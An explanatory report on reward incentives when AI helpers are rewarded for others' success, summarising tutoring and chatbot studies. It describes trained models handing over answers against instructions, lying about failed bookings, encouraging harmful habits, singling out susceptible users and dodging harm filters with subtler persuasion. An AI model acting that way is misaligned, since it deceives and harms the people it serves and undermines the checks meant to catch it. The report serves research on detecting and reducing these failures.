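# Rewarding an AI for another agent's success, and the incentive to steer that agent

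## What it means to reward an AI for another agent's success

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems are rewarded for someone else's results. A tutoring program can score a point when a student solves a problem, and a chatbot can score one when a user rates an answer highly. In this report, the helper is the AI, and the helped party is the person or artificial agent whose results count. A success reward is any reward the helper receives based on the helped party's outcomes, abilities or reported satisfaction. Success rewards are an obvious way to build a useful assistant, but they have a known weakness: the score often rises when the assistant does the person's work for them or changes what the person is trying to do.

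### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

The usual way to train a helper of this kind is reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher reward, which is just a number. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then observes the next state and the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions in each situation, to increase the total reward. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains that the learner gets no explicit target, only a signal of how well it did, so it has no correct action to copy.

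For a tutoring program, the state might be the conversation so far and the action the next message. The reward could be 1 if the student's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Early in training, the program tries many kinds of messages. Over many conversations, it sends more of the kinds that tended to come before right answers. A right answer gets the same reward whether the student understood the method or copied the result from the tutor's last message.

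### Why use someone else's result as the score

The main attraction of rewarding a helper for another agent's success is that nobody has to tell the helper how to help. Good advice is hard to specify in advance, but its results are often easy to check. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models, which are programs that produce text. A small model, the advisor, writes advice on a task. A second model, whose internals the researchers cannot alter, reads the advice and produces an answer. The answer's score becomes the advisor's reward, so the method needs no expert examples of good advice.

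One task was to work out a person's tax bill or refund from the full filing instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of the cases right alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor, and 76.8% with a trained one. The same trained advisor raised the score of GPT-5.2, a stronger model that had played no part in the training, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set had only 25 problems, so the exact sizes of these differences are somewhat uncertain, but the drop with the untrained advisor suggests that the gains came from training the advisor and not from adding a second model.

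Another of their tests was closer to helping people. Each simulated user had a preferred length for a written review, between 10 and 1,000 words, which the instructions did not state. Early in training, the advisor made up preferences. By the end, its advice matched the real ones, and the average reward was 0.94 out of 1. The researchers had hinted that the advisor should consider the length of the review, but it could learn each user's preferred length only from the scores. Without the hint, the advisor eventually did just as well, but it needed 20 passes through the training examples instead of 5.

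A second reason, which matters more when the helped party is human, is that people's goals can be hard to express, ambiguous or even contradictory, as Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) point out in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They study pairs of artificial agents in which a leader pursues its own goal and a helper's performance is measured by the reward the leader achieves. In one of their grid worlds, the leader's goal is an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. A helper that receives the leader's reward can discover the switch by trial and error, without being told about the door.

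That works because the researchers can read the leader's reward directly, which they mostly can't do with people. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that agents rarely have direct access to a number that corresponds to human preferences. Designers therefore use something they can observe or compute, such as a correct answer, a rating, or empowerment (roughly, how much a person's actions can affect what happens next). Or they build an assistance game, in which the human and the AI receive the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on.

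### Helping, replacing and steering

One of three ways a helper can raise its reward for another agent's success is to help, which means making that agent better able to reach the goal it already had. In *AvE* (2020), a method for assisting people whose goals are unknown, the helper clears a path so that the person can get to the goal on their own.

Replacing means doing the task for the party being helped. Whether this is a fault depends on what the person wanted. Someone who needs a finished tax return loses nothing if the software fills it in, but a student who wants to learn algebra loses the practice if the software solves the problems. The tax advisor above could in principle have earned its reward by doing the arithmetic itself and passing on the total, and the result would have been just as good for a tax office.

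Steering means raising the reward by changing the helped agent's goals, beliefs or choices in ways it did not ask for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has been trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her unhealthy routine. Alice ends up truly satisfied, and the high reward accurately reflects how she feels at the end. The Alice who made the original request might have been horrified by this outcome, and it is not obvious whether the earlier or the later Alice should have authority.

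### What "incentive" means

Researchers usually claim that an AI system has an incentive to do something, which is a weaker claim than that it wants to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that an incentive for a behaviour exists, informally, if the behaviour increases the reward the system receives during training. Alice's assistant can therefore have an incentive to soothe her whether or not it intends to. If a system can get more reward by influencing a particular variable, such as a person's preferences, it has a control incentive over that variable.

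*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intention. Intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive exists if the best available policies would benefit from control over the variable. Control incentives depend on the reward and the environment, so one can often identify them before training anything, and without deciding whether a machine can have purposes.

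However, a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training, because its capacity is low, or because learning settled on a decent policy and stopped improving. The incentive may also be weak if the system's outputs have little effect on people. A recommender system, which picks the posts or videos a user sees, cannot addict anyone with a single recommendation, but one that optimises over many steps could change a user gradually. Bad behaviour can also appear when the reward doesn't encourage it, for instance when a language model imitates manipulative text in its training data. Carroll, Chan and colleagues nonetheless expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

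### An invented example

In this invented example, a person wants to translate difficult Latin passages and succeeds 30% of the time. A helper can coach them, which raises their success rate to 60%. It can translate the passage for them, succeeding 95% of the time. Or it can talk them into choosing an easy passage, which they translate correctly 90% of the time.

The designer must decide what counts as success, and there are several reasonable candidates:

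- **(a)** success at whatever goal the person ends up with;
- **(b)** the original goal, no matter who reaches it;
- **(c)** the person's success later, alone, on a new passage as hard as the first.

| What the helper does | (a) | (b) | (c) | (c), but the person picks the new passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Does the task itself | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
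| Talks the person into an easier goal | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Coaching scores lowest under (a). A helper that tries all three approaches and repeats the one that scored best will end up translating the passages itself. If something prevents that, it will persuade people not to attempt difficult Latin. Measure (b) keeps the original passage as the goal, and persuasion scores zero under it because nobody translates that passage. Translating the passage for the person still scores 0.35 higher than coaching.

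Only (c) favours coaching. The figure for coaching is 0.50 rather than 0.60 because some of the benefit is lost once the coach leaves, but the other two options leave the person's ability unchanged. Coaching's advantage depends on who chooses the passage for the later test. If the person chooses it, someone the helper has persuaded to avoid difficult Latin picks an easy one, and persuasion again has the highest figure, at 0.90.

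Rewarding the helper only for improvement over the person's initial 30% does not help, because it subtracts 0.30 from every entry and leaves their order unchanged. A designer could keep (a) and penalise the helper for unwanted behaviour. With perfect detection, the penalty would have to exceed 0.35 for doing the task and 0.30 for persuasion. If a check catches the helper doing the task only half the time, the penalty for that must exceed 0.70. If the check also wrongly flags coaching one time in five, coaching is sometimes penalised too, and the requirement becomes 0.60 − 0.2*F* > 0.95 − 0.5*F*, where *F* is the penalty. *F* must then be above about 1.17, which is more than the reward for a certain success. Penalties can work, but detection errors increase the size of the penalty needed.

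Measure (c) also has a weakness that the table does not show. Suppose the helper coaches and then also finishes the translation, and the person still scores 0.50 on the later test. The reward is the same as for coaching alone, so training does not discourage the extra step. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, found something like this with AI tutors and a simulated student. They tested the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden, which is similar to (c). A tutor trained on that test without further constraints still handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, and the student's measured gain was about the same as under a tutor that did so half as often. Their explanation is that training does not remove a behaviour that doesn't lower the reward.

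### Steering and welcome influence

Coaching also changes what a person believes and does, so influence cannot be the problem in itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object to some researchers' proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulation, because it would label as manipulative a system that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning. Such a system is designed to have an incentive to change students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. People can also ask to be influenced, for example by a recommender system that gets them to learn more mathematics. The definition of steering therefore requires that the person did not ask for the change.

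Their paper sorts existing notions of manipulation by four criteria. The first is incentive, and the second is intent, meaning that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Requiring intent excludes accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tries once at random during training, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. The third is covertness, or how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change them. The paper treats covertness as a likely prerequisite for manipulation, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they do not.

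Harm is the fourth criterion and probably the most contested. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations by relying on inertia, and people disagree about whether that is harmful. It's also unclear what to compare an influenced person with. If the standard is their earlier self, every change counts as damage, even becoming better informed by reading a newspaper.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. They consider this process always harmful, even if the person ends up no worse off. Rational persuasion instead relies on transparent goals and on evidence that the person can scrutinise. Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between the two, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

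Steering is broader than manipulation because it includes open pressure. In the Latin example, the helper might answer a question by saying that the passage is too advanced and giving honest reasons, which is advice. It might quietly exaggerate the difficulty, which is manipulation on most accounts. Or it might keep nagging after the person has said no, which is unwelcome even though it hides nothing. If each of these leads to the easy passage, each earns 0.90 under measure (a). They differ in how the person came to change their mind, which a success reward of that form does not measure.

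Inspecting the helper's messages recovers some of that information, though perhaps less than hoped. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In most conditions, participants chatted with a Google model that had covert instructions to argue for one side. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. A success reward depends on the change in the person, so a filter that counts suspicious phrases may miss much effective steering.

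This report first covers tutors rewarded for their students' answers, chatbots that learn from their users' approval, assistants that share a goal only the person knows, assistants that can change what a person wants, and assistants rewarded for increasing a person's control. It then covers the people nearby whom such an assistant is not helping, an objective based on how many goals people can reach, artificial agents that share or shape each other's rewards, and rewards that leave out effects passing through the person.

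## Tutors rewarded for what their students get right

AI tutors provide the clearest measurements of a helper that raises its reward by doing the task itself. Researchers can check whether the student's answer is right and count how often the tutor resorts to solution handover, which means giving the student the answer outright or leaving only a trivial step. Two studies led from ETH Zurich trained language models as mathematics tutors and rewarded them for what a simulated student got right after the lesson. The studies tested the student in different ways, which changed how much handover could raise the tutor's reward.

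### Rewarding the right answer

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used two small open models. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose parameters stayed frozen. Every problem had a single numerical answer, and the student solved about a quarter of the problems without help.

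Training repeated five steps:

1. The tutor and the student discuss a problem for up to 16 turns. In about half of the conversations the student opens with an attempt, and in the rest the tutor goes first.
2. The student writes out a full solution eight times, with the conversation still in view. The share of correct solutions is the solve rate.
3. A third language model acts as judge. It checks for handover and, separately, for poor style, such as long messages or a tutor that does most of the talking. A single rejection fails the conversation.
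4. The tutor's reward is the solve rate, minus a penalty λ (lambda) if the conversation failed.
5. The training algorithm compares eight conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's messages in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

When λ is 0, the tutor receives no penalty for handover. With a small λ, handover still increases the tutor's reward whenever it raises the solve rate by more than λ. The solve rate cannot exceed 1, so a λ above 1 gives every failed conversation a lower reward than every passed one.

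The researchers trained a separate tutor for each of several values of λ and tested them on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family counted the handovers, in case the tutors had only learned to satisfy the training judge.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
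| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Rewarding success alone roughly tripled the student's improvement, but it also tripled how often the tutor gave away the answer. The tutor was instructed never to reveal the answer, but it learned to do so during training. In one conversation, the tutor trained with λ = 0 worked through an equation case by case in its opening message and ended with the sum the problem asked for.

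The penalty reduced handover, though not smoothly. The tutor with λ = 1.0 did slightly worse on both measures than the one with λ = 0.75, so small differences between neighbouring rows probably mean little. Still, the tutor with λ = 1.5 beat the untrained model on both measures. The success reward also helped the student improve. When the researchers dropped the solve rate and rewarded only the judges' approval, handover fell to 3.4%, but the student improved by just 7.6 points.

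It is less clear how much of the improvement was learning, because the student could copy from the tutor. It took the final test on the problem they had just discussed and could still see the tutor's messages. Some of the drop from 36.2 to 21.2 points may therefore reflect less copying rather than less understanding. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure would test the student later to see whether the learning transfers.

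It is also hard to judge whether a tutor has handed over the solution, as the paper's own example of good teaching shows. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9, and the student must work out what the right key would have given. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 wrongly told the student that the correct answer was 81, said that it was not giving the answer away, and then asked for the answer. The student replied 81, and the tutor congratulated it on working this out alone.

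### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 study, changed the test to resemble the later, unaided one that favoured coaching in the Latin example. They argue that if telling the student the answer raises the score, a penalty for doing so always conflicts with the rest of the reward, and the quality of the teaching depends on how the two are balanced.

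The student is the same frozen Llama model. Before any conversation, it attempts the test problem 16 times, and the share of correct solutions is the baseline. The order matters because a tutor that could influence the baseline could make the student do badly at first and then get credit for the recovery.

The tutor and student then discuss a related problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, created the pairs by rewriting existing problems with new numbers or a new story while keeping the method of solution. For example, the tutor might help with the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. On the test, the student would have to find the same sum for 34,034, which is 50, so remembering the first answer wouldn't help. The data set contains 8,671 such pairs.

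After the conversation, the student makes 16 attempts at the new problem. It can see its own earlier messages, but the software has replaced each of the tutor's messages with the word "hidden". A frozen model has no memory apart from the text in front of it, so the student "learns" only in the sense that it has written down reasoning it can reuse.

The basic reward is the normalised learning gain, a measure from education research. If *p* is the share of correct solutions before the conversation and *q* the share after it, then:

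- gain = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) if the student improved;
- gain = *q* − *p* if it did not.

A student who goes from 20% to 40% has a gain of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. One who goes from 60% to 70% has the same gain, 0.10/0.40. Both have closed a quarter of the distance to a perfect score, so the tutor has no reason to prefer students who start out weak or strong.

The reward also depends on two pass-or-fail checks, called gates. A judge model votes three times on each, and the majority decides. A tutor fails the correctness gate if it makes a false statement or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected. It fails the handover gate if it states the answer first, lays out the whole solution, or names the key method before the student has attempted anything. A tutor that gives away the key step by phrasing it as a question also fails. A conversation that fails either gate gets a reward of −0.2, whatever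 the student's gain. For conversations that pass both, a discount for long messages and long private reasoning reduces any positive gain.

The 2025 study had tried a similar all-or-nothing rule with its original test. Handover was 5.3%, but the student improved by only 12.6 points, barely more than with the untrained tutor. Forbidding handover under that test also removed an easy source of reward, whereas handover should bring no advantage under the new test.

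### Why handover survived

The new test alone does not eliminate handover. Macina and colleagues trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor, each missing one part of the design, to see what each part contributes. They also used an automatic scorer to compare each tutor's next message with what a human teacher wrote at the same point in a recorded lesson.

| Version of the tutor | Normalised gain | Conversations with handover | Message scored above the human teacher's |
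|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

A fourth version, in which the tutor's words stayed visible during the test, had a gain of 0.24. Its handover rate of 13% is unreliable because about 40% of its conversations hit the length limit and 27% of the tutor's messages reached the student blank, so those messages could not give anything away.

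The simulated student gained about 0.24 whether it had constructed the solution or copied it, so the reward did not discourage tutors from giving answers. Language models tend to give answers by default, and training with this reward did not remove that tendency.

The gates supply the missing penalty for handing over the solution. They also need less tuning than λ did, because handover no longer raises the gain and so no part of the reward works against them. The same settings worked for tutors from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Some handover remained, at a rate of 31% for the smallest tutor after training and 9% for the largest, whose rate was unchanged. The big reduction was in a 14-billion-parameter model, which handed over the solution in 98% of conversations before training and 32% after.

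Hiding the tutor's messages also left a loophole. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which moved the answer into the part of the conversation that stayed visible. The final correctness gate rejects such dictation. Other tutors exchanged pleasantries while the student improved on its own.

That second trick worked because the gain includes whatever the student achieves just by writing down its own attempts. With the untrained 4-billion-parameter model as tutor, the student still gained 0.10, although 70% of the tutor's messages were blank. Tutors that handed over the solution in more than four-fifths of conversations had gains of 0.13 or 0.14. To isolate the tutor's contribution, one would therefore have to subtract both the pre-test score and the gain of a student who spent the same number of turns with a silent tutor. Macina and colleagues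 call the simulated gain a weak instrument for ranking tutors and base their claims about quality on separate benchmarks.

### What training added and removed

The researchers also classified their largest tutor's teaching moves before and after training, using scenes from real lessons and a different simulated student. Explanations fell from 18.5% of its moves to 3.9% and supplying answers from 15.5% to 2.2%; the gates penalise both. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%.

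No part of the reward is specifically for justification. The researchers offer the plausible explanation that a student who justifies a step writes out reasoning that is still available during the test. But the tutor's instructions during training also stated that students remember best what they put into their own words, so the reward may not be the only cause.

The share of moves in which the tutor set the student independent work fell to 0.0%. Teachers set such work as part of support fading, the gradual withdrawal of help as a student becomes more capable. The benefits of fading build up over many problems, but each training conversation covered one problem and ended with one test. Training removed the move because the tutor was never rewarded for a student's later improvement. A tutor will not learn to withdraw help if the test always comes straight after the help, even if the test measures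 what the student can do alone.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a longer horizon is possible, in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. For a random half of the students, a reinforcement learning system chose the difficulty of each next practice problem. It estimated what the student knew, simulated many possible sequences of problems, and picked the first problem of the sequence with the best predicted performance. The other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. All students had the same chatbot for questions.

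Among the 770 students analysed, those given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an in-person written exam taken without AI. The system optimised predictions from its own model of the student, and the exam was an independent check. The system could only choose exercises, so it could not give students the solutions. Limiting what a helper can do is a simpler safeguard than detecting bad behaviour afterwards, though it would not suit a tutor that teaches by talking.

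### Rewarding the teaching instead

The reward can also leave out the student's success. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor on a judge model's scores for eight qualities of a whole conversation, including accuracy, guidance, emotional support and control of handover. An outside evaluator's score for handover control rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100. In blind comparisons of conversations, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor in 64% of cases and the original version in 31%.

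This removes the direct reward for a correct answer, but the tutor can now gain by pleasing the judge. Adding reinforcement learning lengthened conversations from an average of 6.8 rounds to 16.7, while the scores for guidance went up. A penalty on extra turns brought the final version back to 6.9 rounds without lowering the overall score. More fundamentally, the reward doesn't measure whether a student can solve a problem afterwards, so a lesson could satisfy the judge on all eight qualities and teach very little.

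### How far to trust the handover figures

Handover rates from different studies are not comparable. In the 2025 study, untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handed over the solution in 29.3% of conversations. When Macina and colleagues ran the same model through their own test, its handover rate was 93%. Their test differed in several ways, including the judge, the instructions and a much stricter definition of handover. The tutor from the 2025 study had a handover rate of 83% on that test, only somewhat better than its untrained version.

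In that test, with the tutor's words hidden, students gained 0.22 on the problem they had been taught by the 2025 tutor, compared with 0.18 for the untrained model. On a new problem, they gained 0.13 with the 2025 tutor and 0.14 with the untrained model. Training the tutor on success at the tutored problem thus seems to have helped students slightly on that problem but not on a new one.

The 2026 comparison of versions used one model size and one training run for each, so a repeat with different random choices might shift the numbers. A tutor can also learn to exploit the habits and errors of a single frozen student. That student has no working memory to overload and no feelings to hurt, which may be one reason encouragement stayed at about 2% of the trained tutor's moves.

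Both studies also trained their tutors with a student whose instructions said it would do best to work with the teacher. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested tutors with simulated students who wanted only the answer. Under mild pressure, the 2025 tutor revealed the answer in about one conversation in six. Under persistent and skilful pressure, it did so in at least three-quarters of conversations, about as often as its untrained version, though a couple of turns later. No student in its training had argued back, so it had little chance to learn how to refuse one.

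Two simple defences helped. The tutor can reason privately before replying, or other models can check each reply and rewrite any that reveals the answer. Under the strongest pressure, a tutor with 32 billion parameters gave away the answer in most conversations without a defence, but in only a few percent with either one. A tutor with 7 billion parameters still gave it away often, even with these defences.

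Real students vary in how much they want a tutor to give them the answer. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed 330 students and found that only 3.0% wanted the answer directly. But *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) found that students under severe time pressure resisted Socratic questioning they could not skip, and one interviewee asked for the answer together with an explanation. What students say they want from a tutor may not predict what they ask for when a deadline is close.

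AI tutors seem to give away solutions less often in actual use than under simulated pressure. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) found that the last message gave the solution in 14.5% of 379 conversations between cybersecurity students and a tutor with Socratic instructions. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 878 school students whose teachers wrote the AI's instructions. A rule against direct answers was associated with an 8.5-point lower rate of final answers from the AI. Both systems were ordinary chatbots with good instructions, and neither was trained on a reward for student success, so these figures don't show what such a reward would produce.

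### Evidence from human learners

Neither of the two ETH Zurich studies tested its tutors on people, and few studies in the wider field have measured human learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models and found that ten had done so. One of those ten tested whether the learning lasted or transferred to new material.

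*StudentSim* (2026) makes the simulated student more like a real learner by training it on records of real chess players. The tutor sees a position and the player's mistaken move, then offers guidance. Its reward depends on how much better the simulated player's revised move is, according to the chess program Stockfish. In a study with human experts, this tutor did better than one trained without reinforcement learning and better than one whose simulated student was GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. A more realistic student may thus make the reward harder to exploit, though the reward still measures success on the same position the tutor gave guidance on.

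There is good evidence that AI tutors can teach people without being trained on student success. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor, or no tutoring, then tested them without help on new questions in the style of the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. People with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than people with no tutoring, and by about as much as people with human tutors. The AI tutors ran on general-purpose models with simple instructions, and the researchers withheld the final test from them so that they could not teach to it.

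*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools, in which the measured benefit of tutoring depended heavily on the choice of test. Pupils who got a mathematics question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor, then tried the same question again. After a chat with a human tutor, 91.2% got it right, compared with 65.4% after a hint. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 60.7% and 56.2%, so the advantage fell from nearly 26 percentage points to less than 5. Some of that drop is natural because the next topic is different, but a tutor rewarded for the retry would get credit for the larger advantage.

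In the trial, human tutors checked the AI tutor's messages before sending them. The AI's pupils succeeded 93.0% of the time on the retry and 66.2% on the next topic, where they scored 5.5 points higher than human tutors' pupils, with an uncertainty range from −1.4 to 12.4. The supervisors' edits also suggest that a tutor can withhold too much. The most common reason for an edit (44.3% of cases) was to adjust the pace before the pupil became frustrated, often because the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had understood.

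## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Researchers can mark a mathematics student's answer right or wrong, but most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Developers therefore often ask users to rate the responses, for example with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The reward for helping the user then depends on the user's own rating, which the chatbot can improve by being useful or by changing the user's mood or beliefs.

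### From a thumbs-up to a reward

Users rate very few messages, so a developer can train a second model to predict the ratings they would have given. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that people can attach to its chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart. The researchers collected a million examples from real conversations, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would get one. That probability became part of the chatbot's reward. During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score.

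A rating can reflect only what the user knows and feels at the time. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, treat an immediate rating as the benefit that the user expects after the conversation:

expected benefit = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *b*(*s*) is the probability the user assigns to it, and *U*(*s*) is how well things turn out for the user if *s* is the true state. In one test case, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The shopper's benefit is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable set, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable set.

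Suppose that no set in the shop has 8K. An honest chatbot leaves the shopper with nothing to buy and an expected benefit of 0. A dishonest one might make the shopper 90% sure that a particular set is the cheapest with 8K. The shopper's expected benefit is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, although the real benefit is −1. The chatbot has raised its rating by changing only *b*. It could also raise its rating through flattery, since a flattered user may press the heart regardless of how good the advice was.

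### The targeted-manipulation experiments

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of how much a chatbot trained on its users' approval can manipulate them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, in four kinds of simulated conversation.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
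|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, but the booking fails with an error the user cannot see | Lie that it succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user to try it |
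| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations and treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then used KTO, a training method that learns from separate good and bad examples, to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. The next round used the updated model.

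At first, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of its replies in the advice setting. Within a few rounds, it learned the behaviours in the table. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medication from work, selling it, and replacing it after a win. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this training.

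No real users took part, and parts of the set-up are contrived. For example, the booking tool consistently fails, and users who follow the harmful advice go on to have a good experience, which raises their later ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that repeating the experiment on real people would be costly and ethically difficult. They wanted to show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, and did not try to estimate how often it would. They cite a study of real people by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people judging their answers.

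### Singling out susceptible users

Users in therapy-like conversations would probably not all reward bad advice, so the researchers divided them into susceptible users, who rated encouragement highly, and others, who did not. The users' profiles contained hints of this difference, describing susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as making their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest average reward because it gets the extra reward from susceptible users without lowering everyone else's ratings.

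The model could also identify susceptible users by a cue unrelated to gullibility. In another version, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned that those who liked red were susceptible and those who liked blue were not. In a third version, both groups started with identical profiles and messages, so the model could tell them apart only as they talked. It made more mistakes in this version, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

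Paid raters give a model less opportunity for this, because it usually has no information about which rater will judge its reply. It can exploit weaknesses that raters share, but it can't tailor its behaviour to one person.

### Adding safety data and judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into every round, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data.

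They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harm, though none was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. In one reply, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for a judge to recognise as misconduct, and it still helps the model avoid a bad rating for the booking error.

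In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed.

Existing safety tests also often missed the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change at all. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the model behave more safely in the therapy setting. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour, so developers would need to inspect conversations like those in training.

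### Later experiments with more models

Safety training sometimes offers more protection than the 2024 results suggest. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated the therapy, advice and politics settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and they measured how much more harmfully each model behaved towards these users than towards the rest.

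They also changed the training method to GRPO. In the original experiments, a single unusual reply could become a training example if its conversation ranked among the best of 160. GRPO compares five replies to the same user, so a model that hardly ever writes harmful replies has few of them to reinforce.

In the therapy setting, larger models exploited susceptible users less. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the advice and politics settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

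To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice setting more like the therapy one in steps. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The correlation came close to the therapy result only once the profiles openly described some users as vulnerable and both groups wrote in the same style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a message that seeks approval.

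Size alone does not explain the protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The researchers also could not use the models' initial replies to predict which ones would go wrong. Three of the Qwen models treated both groups alike at first, but one of them ended up worse than the smallest Qwen models.

This study also relied on simulated ratings, and each run used only 600 training prompts, so longer training might still overcome the larger models' resistance. Besides rewarding harm, its simulated users in the therapy and advice settings tended to give higher ratings to replies that asked them a question, which gave models a harmless way to improve their ratings.

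### Training on real users' reactions

Meta's experiment shows the effect of rewarding approval from real people. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

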